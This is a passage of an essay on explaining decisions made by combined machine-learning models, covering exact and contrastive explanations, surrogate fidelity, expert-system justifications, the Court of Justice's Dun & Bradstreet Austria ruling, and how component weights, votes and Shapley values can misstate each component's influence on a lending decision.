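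This is good evidence against the claim that exact explanations always take too much computation. The evidence is weaker for random forests, which often contain hundreds of deep trees. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes earlier solver-based work on random forests as feasible but notes that listing all the explanations for a decision is still difficult.

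Ignatiev and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with boosted trees. They tried to list every alternative case that reversed a prediction with the fewest changes, but the search ran out of time for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. For the others, the median number of nearest alternatives was 19, and one prediction had 17,697. So a lender could find one true explanation quickly but would still have to choose which of many to give. The CFPB's two methods for selecting reasons from a scorecard leave lenders with a similar choice.

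Exact explanations can also be long. The median sufficient reason in these experiments had eight features, whereas the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. Contrastive explanations were much shorter, with a median of one feature, but they do not guarantee that the suggested change will still work if other features change too. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add the features that must stay as they are. In the loan example, paying on time would get the applicant approved only if her income stayed adequate, while having a guarantor would get her approved whatever her income. With these added features, the median length was again eight.

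The explanations are long partly because a sufficient reason must hold "whatever the other features are". Taken literally, this includes applicants who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. Ignatiev and colleagues point to work that excludes such cases by adding background knowledge about the features.

Izza and colleagues shorten explanations differently, by accepting sets of features that preserve the decision in, say, at least 70% of cases. In their example of a small decision tree, all three features must be fixed to guarantee the decision, but fixing one of them gives the same result for 14 of the 20 combinations of the other two. For one type of neural network, such explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than exact ones. However, an explanation that holds in only 70% of cases may leave out a feature that made the difference for this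 applicant.

### Surrogates, representative trees and extracted rules

Another response to this difficulty is to explain a simpler model that behaves almost like the combined one. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) reviews 59 papers that propose ways to interpret a forest. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods that replace the forest with something readable.

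A surrogate learns from the forest's predictions and needs no access to its trees, whereas finding a representative tree requires them. One method picks the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance to the others, where distance can depend on which features the trees split on and how early. Another method builds a new tree, called an artificial representative tree, from splits found in the forest.

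Every path through a tree is an if-then rule. One rule extraction method, inTrees, collects these rules from the forest, removes redundant conditions, and builds an ordered list in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction.

Fidelity is the usual measure of a surrogate's success. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original model agree. For scores, researchers often report $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

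Recent figures vary a lot. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports $R^2$ values between 0.81 and 0.95 for surrogates of a single language model that graded essays. The surrogates were random forests, so a teacher would still need someone to explain them. Simpler summaries of the features reached only moderate values.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one case. On a diabetes dataset, faithfulness to the model ($R^2$) was 0.92 for a tree trained like a neural network, 0.89 for a linear model, and 0.56 for an ordinary decision tree, the familiar kind that fits on a page.

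*Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) uses one to ten representative trees in place of a random forest of 500. Fidelity generally rose with the number of representative trees, but so did the amount a person has to read.

Perfect fidelity is possible in principle. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answers. For models A, B and C, that tree would have one split, on income. But finding such a tree is NP-hard in general, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a forest in every case.

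Without such a guarantee, a surrogate can match nearly all of a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose the lender with models A, B and C has 1,000 applicants:

| | Payments on time | Payments late |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 480 | 20 |
| Inadequate income | 20 | 480 |

A surrogate that approves everyone who pays on time would agree with the lender in 960 cases, a fidelity of 96%. For any of the 480 applicants with an inadequate income and late payments, the surrogate correctly predicts that the lender refuses her, but it gives her late payments as the reason, and they played no part in the lender's decision.

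The surrogate misleads more than the 4% of applicants whose decisions it gets wrong, because it also gives the wrong reason for all 960 decisions it gets right. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity separately for each leaf of a surrogate tree, as the estimated probability that the original model agrees there. That extra detail doesn't help here, because the probability is 96% at both leaves.

Mairhöfer and colleagues likewise warn that a method which closely reproduces a forest's predictions may rely on different variables and so give a misleading explanation of how the forest decides. They therefore also measured how closely each method's use of variables matched the forest's. For classification, inTrees performed best overall on real datasets, but representative trees came closest to the forest's use of variables in the simulations.

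Fidelity to the forest is also easily confused with truth about the world. In one simulation by Kronziel and colleagues, only four of 100 variables directly determined the outcome, and most of the others were pure noise. Artificial representative trees rarely used the noise variables, while trees taken straight from the forest used them much more. Kronziel and colleagues count this in favour of the artificial trees, because it reduces the risk of wrong conclusions about which variables matter.

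That is right for a scientist who wants to learn what drives the outcome, but an applicant needs to know why the forest refused her. If the reason was a noise variable, a tidy artificial tree would hide it.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that imitated a neural network closely but predicted the actual outcomes worse than a linear model trained on the data. The surrogates had copied most of the network's behaviour, but not the part that made it more accurate than simpler models.

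### Combined models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-developed the credit model of Chen and colleagues, draws a more radical conclusion from such problems. She argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. If a surrogate matched the forest perfectly, the lender could replace the forest with it, and any surrogate that doesn't is wrong about the forest's decision for some applicants. She also disputes that readable models have to be much less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features such as income and account age.

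Her dilemma works well against surrogates but doesn't apply to exact explanations. A sufficient reason gives one fact about one decision and isn't meant to replace the forest. That fact is true without exception, even if nobody could write out the whole forest in readable form.

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, provide some support for Rudin on accuracy. They predicted household income from about 4,000 people's answers to an American survey. A single small tree with four rules reached an $R^2$ of 0.28 on new data. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees reached 0.55, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. When Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from the ensemble, shortened many of them, and gave each a weight, the ten rules reached 0.50.

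These $R^2$ values measure accuracy in predicting the respondents' actual incomes, not agreement with the ensemble. That is the right measure for Rudin's purposes, since the ten rules would make the predictions themselves, with no black box to match. The new model adds up its weighted rules, much like an additive scorecard. It loses about a tenth of the ensemble's $R^2$, which many lenders might accept and some would not. The result also comes from a single dataset that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, though they report that the method beats other rule-extraction methods in wider tests.

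The essay-grading results don't count against Rudin's claim. Small linear summaries couldn't reproduce the language model's scores well, but a simple model might still grade essays about as accurately while disagreeing with the language model on individual ones. Rudin's claim is less clearly relevant where the inputs are photographs or free text, as in the used-car study, because there may be no short list of meaningful features to build a readable model from.

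The results of Bassan and colleagues add an important condition to Rudin's advice by showing that readable components aren't enough. A vote between two linear models can be very hard to explain, even though each model is readable. If the lender instead averages their scores and applies a single cut-off, the result is one linear model with averaged weights, and its sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are easy to find.

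The change has a drawback, because a vote can express some decision rules that an average can't. In the example with the target of 100, one model's score rises with the applicant's total and the other's falls. Their average is the same for everyone, so the lender would have to approve all applicants or none.

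## The view that an explanation is judged by what its reader can do with it

On the third view, an explanation is good if it helps its reader respond to the decision. A true statement about a combined model's decision can fail to do this. For example, an applicant who learns that eight features together guaranteed her refusal may still not know which of them to work on, or whether she has grounds to complain.

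This view began with research on expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. Researchers in the 1980s found that showing users exactly what such a program had done could still leave them dissatisfied.

### Why a trace does not justify advice

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout illustrated the problem with an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous. The program therefore lowered the dose for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity to it, such as high blood calcium.

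The program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For high calcium, the explanation was that the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. For a thyroid condition, the explanation listed four actions. Three were record keeping, and the fourth only implied that the dose would go down.

These explanations were accurate because they came straight from the code, but Swartout objected that a doctor couldn't learn from them why a lower dose was reasonable. The reason is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be dangerous. The programmer needed this fact to write the rule, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

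Swartout had seen the effect in informal trials in 1979, when medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

An additive scorecard leaves the same gap, but the gap matters more to a doctor, who has to decide whether to give the dose.

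Programmers could write the medical reasons in advance and store them as text, but nothing would guarantee that the text still matched the code after someone changed it. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the digitalis program. It started from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that worsens its harmful effects, and recorded how each principle led to each piece of code. When a doctor asked for a reason, the system could look up the fact and the principle behind the current step. Its justification was therefore also true of the program, because XPLAIN had used the cited fact to write that step.

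### Building the explanation separately from the reasoning

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, proposed a looser connection between an explanation and the system's reasoning. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Because a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject, they treated explanation as a problem to be solved in its own right.

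In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues describe Wick's system, Rex. The expert system reaches its conclusion in the usual way, and a separate process then builds a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the idea by comparison with human experts. They often can't remember every step they took, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggests this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. An explainer could likewise substitute a simpler strategy when the system's own is too complicated for a user. He also expects explanation to help the system itself, since trying to justify a rule learned from experience may reveal exceptions to it.

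This invites the objection that the explainer makes things up. Wick writes of reconstructing "plausible connections" between elements of the system's reasoning, but these may not be faithful to what the system did. A process that starts with the data and the conclusion and looks for a line of reasoning to connect them may find one that the system never used.

Suppose the lender with models A, B and C refuses an applicant based only on her income. A separate explainer, given the information that late payments often lead to default, could still build a sensible chain of reasoning from her late payments to the refusal. The comparison with human experts doesn't remove this worry, because an expert who fills gaps in her memory from a textbook may describe what the textbook recommends instead of what she did.

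Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed fidelity as the first requirement. They argued that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so it must draw directly on the knowledge the system used to solve the problem. They also wanted explanations to depend on what the user already knows and is trying to achieve, and thought an explanation could be adapted in this way while still reflecting the system's actual reasoning.

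Barzilay and colleagues looked for a middle way between two earlier approaches. Developers had been slow to adopt the framework that grew out of Swartout's work, perhaps because it required so much extra knowledge, while Rex had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. Their own program recommended security measures for computer systems. Its reasoning used a single relation to link five things, including a defence, its location and the damage it prevents. The explanation used a simpler relation between a defence and the damage it prevents. The expert system filled in these simpler facts as it reasoned, so no second process had to infer them afterwards.

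This seems a better model than Rex for explaining combined decisions. Designers can decide in advance what to simplify for the reader, but the facts in the explanation still come from the run that produced the decision.

### Selecting causes and testing explanations by task

The modern case for this view draws heavily on psychology. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Wick and Thompson had similarly complained that traces suited engineers.

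Miller, like Jacovi and Goldberg, stresses that people ask contrastive questions, often without stating the alternative. In one of his examples, a program labels a picture of an arthropod as a spider. Someone who asks why it isn't a beetle needs to hear that it has eight legs while beetles have six, not which features the two share.

People also don't expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and tend to prefer unusual ones. Most people would explain a house fire by a dropped cigarette rather than the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Miller adds that explaining is a social activity, so what is worth saying depends on what the listener already knows.

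This makes the choice of comparison group in US lending notices less awkward, because different groups correspond to different questions. An applicant may want to know why she did worse than people just above the cut-off, or why she did worse than applicants in general, and the answers can differ. The lender still has to find out, or guess, which question she is asking.

Miller's findings describe how people choose causes, and he acknowledges that their choices are biased. An unusual feature may stand out without having affected the decision. The findings are therefore better evidence about the form an explanation should take than about whether its content is right.

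Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose to judge explanations by testing them. The most demanding test has real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their real task and measures whether the explanation helps. A less demanding test uses ordinary people and simplified tasks. The least demanding uses no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. The fidelity of a surrogate is also a measure of this last kind, since computing it doesn't require anyone to read the surrogate.

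One simplified task is to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Another is to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The same explanation can help with the first task and mislead on the second. Someone who believed the surrogate that approves everyone who pays on time would predict nearly all of the lender's decisions correctly. But the same person would wrongly expect every refused applicant with an inadequate income to get the loan if they caught up on their payments.

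How true an explanation must be to be useful therefore depends on the task. A false reason that usually occurs alongside the true one can be good enough for predicting decisions, but not for changing them.

### A refused phone contract at the Court of Justice

European law gives people such a task. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

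Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. An Austrian court found the agency's explanation insufficient in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the decision thought the agency had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

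That court saw clear signs that the information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score the agency sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. If the information was wrong, the statement about equal weighting didn't explain the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended nearly full disclosure. The expert said CK should receive her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. She should also get a list of scores the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

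The Court of Justice, however, held on February 27, 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

People have a right to contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them and to give their own point of view. The court reasoned that they can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision. However complex the system is, the company must explain it in a form that the person can follow.

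This is a serious problem for the view that showing the components is always enough. However, the ruling doesn't prohibit disclosing a formula, and it refers to a *complex* one, so a scorecard with four factors and a cut-off might well satisfy it.

The court also suggests that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation. The Vienna court still decides whether it is enough, and the suggestion doesn't specify which of many possible changes the agency should mention.

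A false explanation would not satisfy the judgment, even if CK found it useful and easy to understand, because the explanation must describe the procedure *actually* applied. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the equally weighted score, the agency must explain the difference.

The two requirements are in some tension. Information about how different data would change the result can't distinguish systems that have different components but give the same results for the same data. If such information is enough, "procedure" can't mean everything that happens inside the system. The most natural reading may be that the court cares about how CK's data affected her result, and much less about the steps in between, though the judgment doesn't say so.

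CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The reader can therefore get a short explanation while the authority or court checks it against the full record.

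### Doctors who review advice and people affected by it

American law applies a similar idea to software for doctors. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration advises developers to describe the software's logic and the data behind it in plain language.

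Swartout's distinction fits this criterion well. A doctor who reads that a program lowered the dose because high calcium increases sensitivity to digitalis can check the patient's calcium and compare the stated reason with what she knows about the drug. She can do much less if she reads only that a factor was set to 0.75. Similarly, if three models recommend treatment and one doesn't, she can see from the vote how much they disagree, but she has no medical reasons to check.

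Under the European ruling, CK needs to know how the agency treated her data so that she can challenge what it did, whereas the American criterion protects the doctor's ability to make her own decision. A good justification might give the doctor enough grounds for that decision even if the software reached its recommendation in another way. But she would then be reviewing grounds that the software didn't use, and couldn't notice an error in those it did.

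Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers another group, people affected by decisions that someone else makes based on a high-risk AI system's output. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Most systems for scoring individuals' credit count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

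The reference to the system's *role* matters for combined decisions. When a loan officer decides with the help of a score, an applicant who is told only her score doesn't know whether the officer followed it, overruled it or hardly looked at it.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 86. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, people may not be able to rely on it in practice before then.

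### Usefulness without truth

The main objection to this view is that usefulness without truth is just persuasion. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, since a good explanation may convince a user to accept an unexpected conclusion. This helps when the conclusion is right. But if an explanation is judged by whether doctors follow the advice after reading it, a false explanation that persuades them is as good as a true one, and the people who supply explanations often want to persuade.

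Southwick even says that an explanation doesn't have to be completely true, as long as it is useful within the user's understanding of the subject. His example is centrifugal force, which teachers use to explain everyday observations to children, although physicists don't count it as a true force.

This example is weaker than it looks. The idea of centrifugal force is useful to a child because it gives roughly the right expectations about what will happen on a merry-go-round, for instance. An applicant who wrongly believes she was refused because of late payments will have the wrong expectations about the thing she wants to change. A simplification can leave out a lot of truth and still be useful, but it has to be right about whatever the reader will act on.

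Southwick's standard for a good explanation is stricter than his remark about truth. He warns that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether people can act on the conclusion or refute it. Most explanations that merely persuade fail this test, because someone given a false reason will spend her effort attacking the wrong thing.

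Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights meaningful words only when its answer is right. This is a harder case, because the highlights really would help users. But the benefit comes from the true information they carry about whether the answer is right. A label reading "probably right" or "probably wrong" would carry the same information without being presented as a reason. So the case shows that a display can be useful without explaining anything, and gives little support to the idea that explanations are allowed to be false.

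Defenders of the view can therefore accept that an explanation must be true, but they reply that truth doesn't determine what to say. When thousands of equally small changes would reverse a prediction, as in the extreme case that Ignatiev and colleagues found, each is a true answer, and only the reader's purpose can determine which few are worth mentioning.

Moore and Paris give a small example of such a selection. Their system advises programmers to replace one command, SETQ, with another, SETF, to make their code easier to maintain. It stores many differences between the two commands but mentions only the one that matters for maintenance, that SETF works in more situations. It also defines a technical term because its record of this user indicates that he doesn't know it. Persuading the user is the explicit goal of the system's internal plan. That is unobjectionable here because every statement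 comes from the same knowledge that produced the advice.

But a selection of true statements can still mislead. Southwick describes work by Joshi and Webber on systems that answer questions truthfully but leave people with false beliefs. Joshi and Webber argue that a system that predicts this must change its answer to prevent it. In one of their examples, a student asks whether she can drop a course. "Yes" may be true, but a helpful adviser would add that taking an incomplete might be better for her.

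Combined models make this kind of mistake easy. The lender could truthfully tell an applicant that model C voted against her because of her late payments. Unless it added that models A and B would still vote against her if she caught up on her payments, she would probably conclude that catching up would help.

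## Do component outputs account for the combined decision?

An applicant with a list of every component's output and weight, and the rule for combining them, can recalculate the decision. But most people reading such a list want to know which component mattered most, whether it helped or hurt them, or why most components gave the result they did. They can get this wrong even if every number is right.

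### Nominal weight and effective influence

Suppose a lender averages two independent risk scores with equal weights. Across all applicants, score A has a standard deviation of 0.20 and score B has one of 0.02. The variance of the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.02)^2 = 0.0100 + 0.0001$$

so A accounts for 99% of the variation in the combined score. B has half the weight, but it is nearly the same for everyone and does little to separate one applicant from another.

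Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, looked for such gaps in six composite indicators, which rank countries or universities by combining several measures into one score. They measured each component's influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which they call its main effect:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid f_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Here $F$ is the index and $f_i$ is one component. A main effect of 0.8 means that the variance of the index is 80% lower, on average, among countries with the same value of that component. The lender's two scores have main effects of 0.99 and 0.01.

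Two of the indices gave these results (for the university ranking, the table covers only the four largest components):

| Index | Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per capita | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| | School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions | 0.40 | 0.81 |
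| | Citations per staff member | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | Staff-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | Employers' opinions | 0.10 | 0.54 |

In the Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of GDP per capita but nearly the same main effect. The four components are so closely correlated that each ranks countries in roughly the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, citations and the staff-student ratio had equal weights, but citations had almost twice the main effect.

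The largest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index. Its components for resource use and a "sustainable world" had the same weight, but one had a main effect of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth. Some of the index's components are negatively correlated, so they partly cancel out. The 2010 Human Development Index did much better, with three equally weighted components whose main effects were between 0.84 and 0.90.

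Rescaling all scores to have the same variance would fix the problem for the lender's two independent scores, but not if components are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are independent of both, the main effects are 0.66 each for teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. For four of the five indices they checked, no set of positive weights would have given the components the relative importance the developers had declared.

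Correlation can also make main effects misleading, as it does with Shapley values. If an index consists entirely of A, and B has a weight of zero but a correlation of 0.9 with A, then B's main effect is 0.81. The published weight still correctly measures how much the result would change if one component changed and the others stayed the same. Raising a country's normalised enrolment score by 0.1 would add 0.011 to the 2009 index, and raising its GDP score by 0.1 would add 0.033.

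Neither number explains an individual case. Suppose both of the lender's scores average 0.50 across applicants, and one applicant has 0.51 on A and 0.54 on B. With equal weights, A raises her combined score 0.005 above the average, and B raises it another 0.020. B therefore accounts for 80% of her difference from the average applicant, but only 1% of the variance across applicants.

The missing information is how each component varies among applicants. If a lender publishes each component's average and spread next to the applicant's score, she can see where she stands out and by how much. This is close to what the CFPB's comparison methods do for scorecards. Publishing the weights to more decimal places, or putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1, would not help, since scores on the same scale can have very different spreads.

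### Voting weight and voting power

In a weighted vote, the gap between weight and influence can be even larger. Suppose three components have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and approving a loan takes more than half of the total weight. No component can approve the loan alone, but any two can. The component with 2% of the weight therefore has as much power as each of the others.

Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, measure this kind of power by applying the Shapley formula to components instead of features. Imagine that the components join a group one at a time, in random order. The component that first brings the group up to the threshold is the pivotal one, and a component's Shapley value is its probability of being pivotal. In the example, the second to join is always pivotal, and each component comes second in two of the six possible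 orders. The values depend heavily on the threshold:

| Weight needed for approval | First component (0.49) | Second component (0.49) | Third component (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At least 0.60 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| At least 0.99 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At 0.60 the third component can never make a difference. At 0.99 the loan needs all three votes, so each component has a veto.

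Rozemberczki and Sarkar use the Shapley value because several of its properties seem reasonable for dividing credit. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, two components that always make the same difference get equal values, and the values add up to the whole result. In their version, each model contributes the probability it gives to the correct answer, divided by the number of models. If the combined model is wrong, they use a second game to divide responsibility for the error in the same way.

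Their method credits components for helping the combined model reach the correct answer, so using it requires knowing that answer. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Explaining the refusal therefore requires replacing the correct answer with the model's actual decision. Suppose three models estimate her probability of default at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the lender refuses anyone with an average of 0.5 or more. The models contribute 0.30, 0.23 and 0.07 to the average of 0.60. The first two are the only pair whose contributions reach the threshold, so each gets half the credit and the third gets none. That seems right, because the lender would have refused her even if the third model had estimated her risk at zero.

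Twenty components can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, so Rozemberczki and Sarkar approximate the values. For nine classifiers on each of three datasets, 26 of the 27 estimates were within 5% of the exact value. They also found that influential components aren't necessarily reliable. In an ensemble of 1,000 neural networks, the larger networks tended to have higher values both when the ensemble was right and when it was wrong.

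Power calculated from weights and a threshold treats every order as equally likely, so it ignores how components actually vote. In the earlier example, models A, B and C each have one third of the power under majority rule, but C's vote never changes the result because A and B always agree.

An ensemble in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) has a related problem. It has three branches with three votes each, and a label needs five of the nine votes. One branch never names the most common labels, which counts as three votes against them, so the other two branches need five of their six votes to assign one of these labels. Someone who saw "three votes against" would naturally take them for a judgment about the case, but that branch votes the same way on those labels in every case.

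For a small panel, the simplest remedy is to publish the threshold and list the combinations of components that can carry a decision. For a large panel, Shapley values are a useful summary. People also need to know how often components vote together and whether any of them can vote only one way, which requires a record of past votes. Reporting the weights more exactly adds nothing, since the third component would have the same power with a weight of 0.01 or 0.2, as long as the other two split the rest equally.

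### Learned weights that reverse a component's meaning

When a model learns its weights from data, a component's favourable output can count against the applicant. Suppose A and B each estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone with a combined score of at least 0.5. From past loans, the combined model has learned the rule

$$F = 1.5A - 0.5B$$

For an applicant with $A = 0.6$ and $B = 0.9$, both components favour approval, but $F = 0.90 - 0.45 = 0.45$ and the lender refuses. With a less favourable B of 0.7, her score would have been 0.55 and she would have got the loan.

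This looks like a mistake in training, but it can be the most accurate rule available. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the components' errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. If neither component is biased and the weights add up to 1, the best weight for B is

$$w_B = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

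With $\sigma_A = 0.1$, $\sigma_B = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.875$, this gives B a weight of −0.5 and leaves A with 1.5. The variance of the combined error is 37.5% lower than that of A's error alone.

The reason is easier to see if we write the same rule as $F = A - 0.5(B - A)$. B tends to make the same errors as A, only larger, so when B is above A, A is probably too high as well, and the combined model lowers it. B's 0.9 therefore serves as a correction to A, which grows with the gap between them.

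Negative weights are always a sign of high correlation, according to *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016). In this example, B's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds $\sigma_A/\sigma_B = 0.5$. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights arise from combining highly correlated forecasts that have similar variances. Components trained on the same loans to predict the same outcome could easily produce such forecasts.

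The weights can also be sensitive to estimation error. If the lender had estimated the correlation as 0.75 instead of 0.875, B's weight would be −0.25, the applicant's score would be 0.525, and she would get the loan. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that uncertainty in weights estimated from a limited history of errors adds to the variance of the combined forecast.

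Many designers avoid the problem by not allowing negative weights. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) reports that Leo Breiman, who developed stacked regression, settled on non-negative weights because they seemed to perform best. He argued that non-negative weights that add up to 1 work well because they keep the result between the lowest and highest component outputs. Components at 0.6 and 0.9 could then not produce a score of 0.45. For classification, however, *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) finds that stacking can improve accuracy even when negative weights are allowed.

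The constraint also changes the decision. In the example, the best non-negative weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the applicant scores 0.6 and gets the loan. Radchenko and colleagues say that the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero has merits but isn't optimal. A lender might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for a rule that applicants can follow, such as one with non-negative weights, as in the credit model of Chen and colleagues. But the lender would then have to use that rule to make its decisions, not only to explain them.

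In an extreme case, a useful component is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one component grades a used car's condition from a photograph but gives higher grades to brighter pictures, and another measures only the brightness. Brightness is unrelated to the car's condition, but subtracting the right amount of it from the grade makes the grade more accurate. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that several explanation methods give suppressors some importance when features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats this as a defect, partly because people tend to assume that an important feature is related to the outcome.

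That objection is correct about what the importance score suggests to readers. But a method that gave brightness no importance would misrepresent the decision. The correction always depends on brightness, and if it was imperfect, a darker photograph of the same car would have changed the combined grade. It seems better to report the importance together with the component's role.

It would help the refused applicant to also know the direction of each component's effect and, where possible, the reason for it. The lender could tell her that B's estimate lowered her score because B tends to exaggerate A's errors. Marking both outputs "approve" would make the explanation worse, as would showing the sizes of the weights without their signs.

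### Unanimous votes and redundant components

A component is pivotal if changing its output alone would reverse the decision. When three or more components vote unanimously under majority rule, no component is pivotal. If only pivotal components mattered, such a decision would have no explanation in terms of its components, while each member of a one-vote majority would fully explain the result.

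Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this by asking how far a vote is from being pivotal. If $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make a component pivotal, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. If the result is 6 to 5, no other voter has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

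Shapley values divide up the same victories differently. Suppose a decision needs a majority of all the votes, and only votes in favour count towards it:

| Result | Would one changed vote reverse it? | Degree of responsibility of each winning vote | Shapley value of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | yes | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11 to 0 | no | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 1,001 to 0 | no | 1/501 | 1/1,001 |

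The Shapley values always add up to 1. The degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the close vote and to about 1.8 in the 11 to 0 vote. Degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", according to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). If a lender reported "one sixth" without naming the measure, the vote could have been either close or unanimous.

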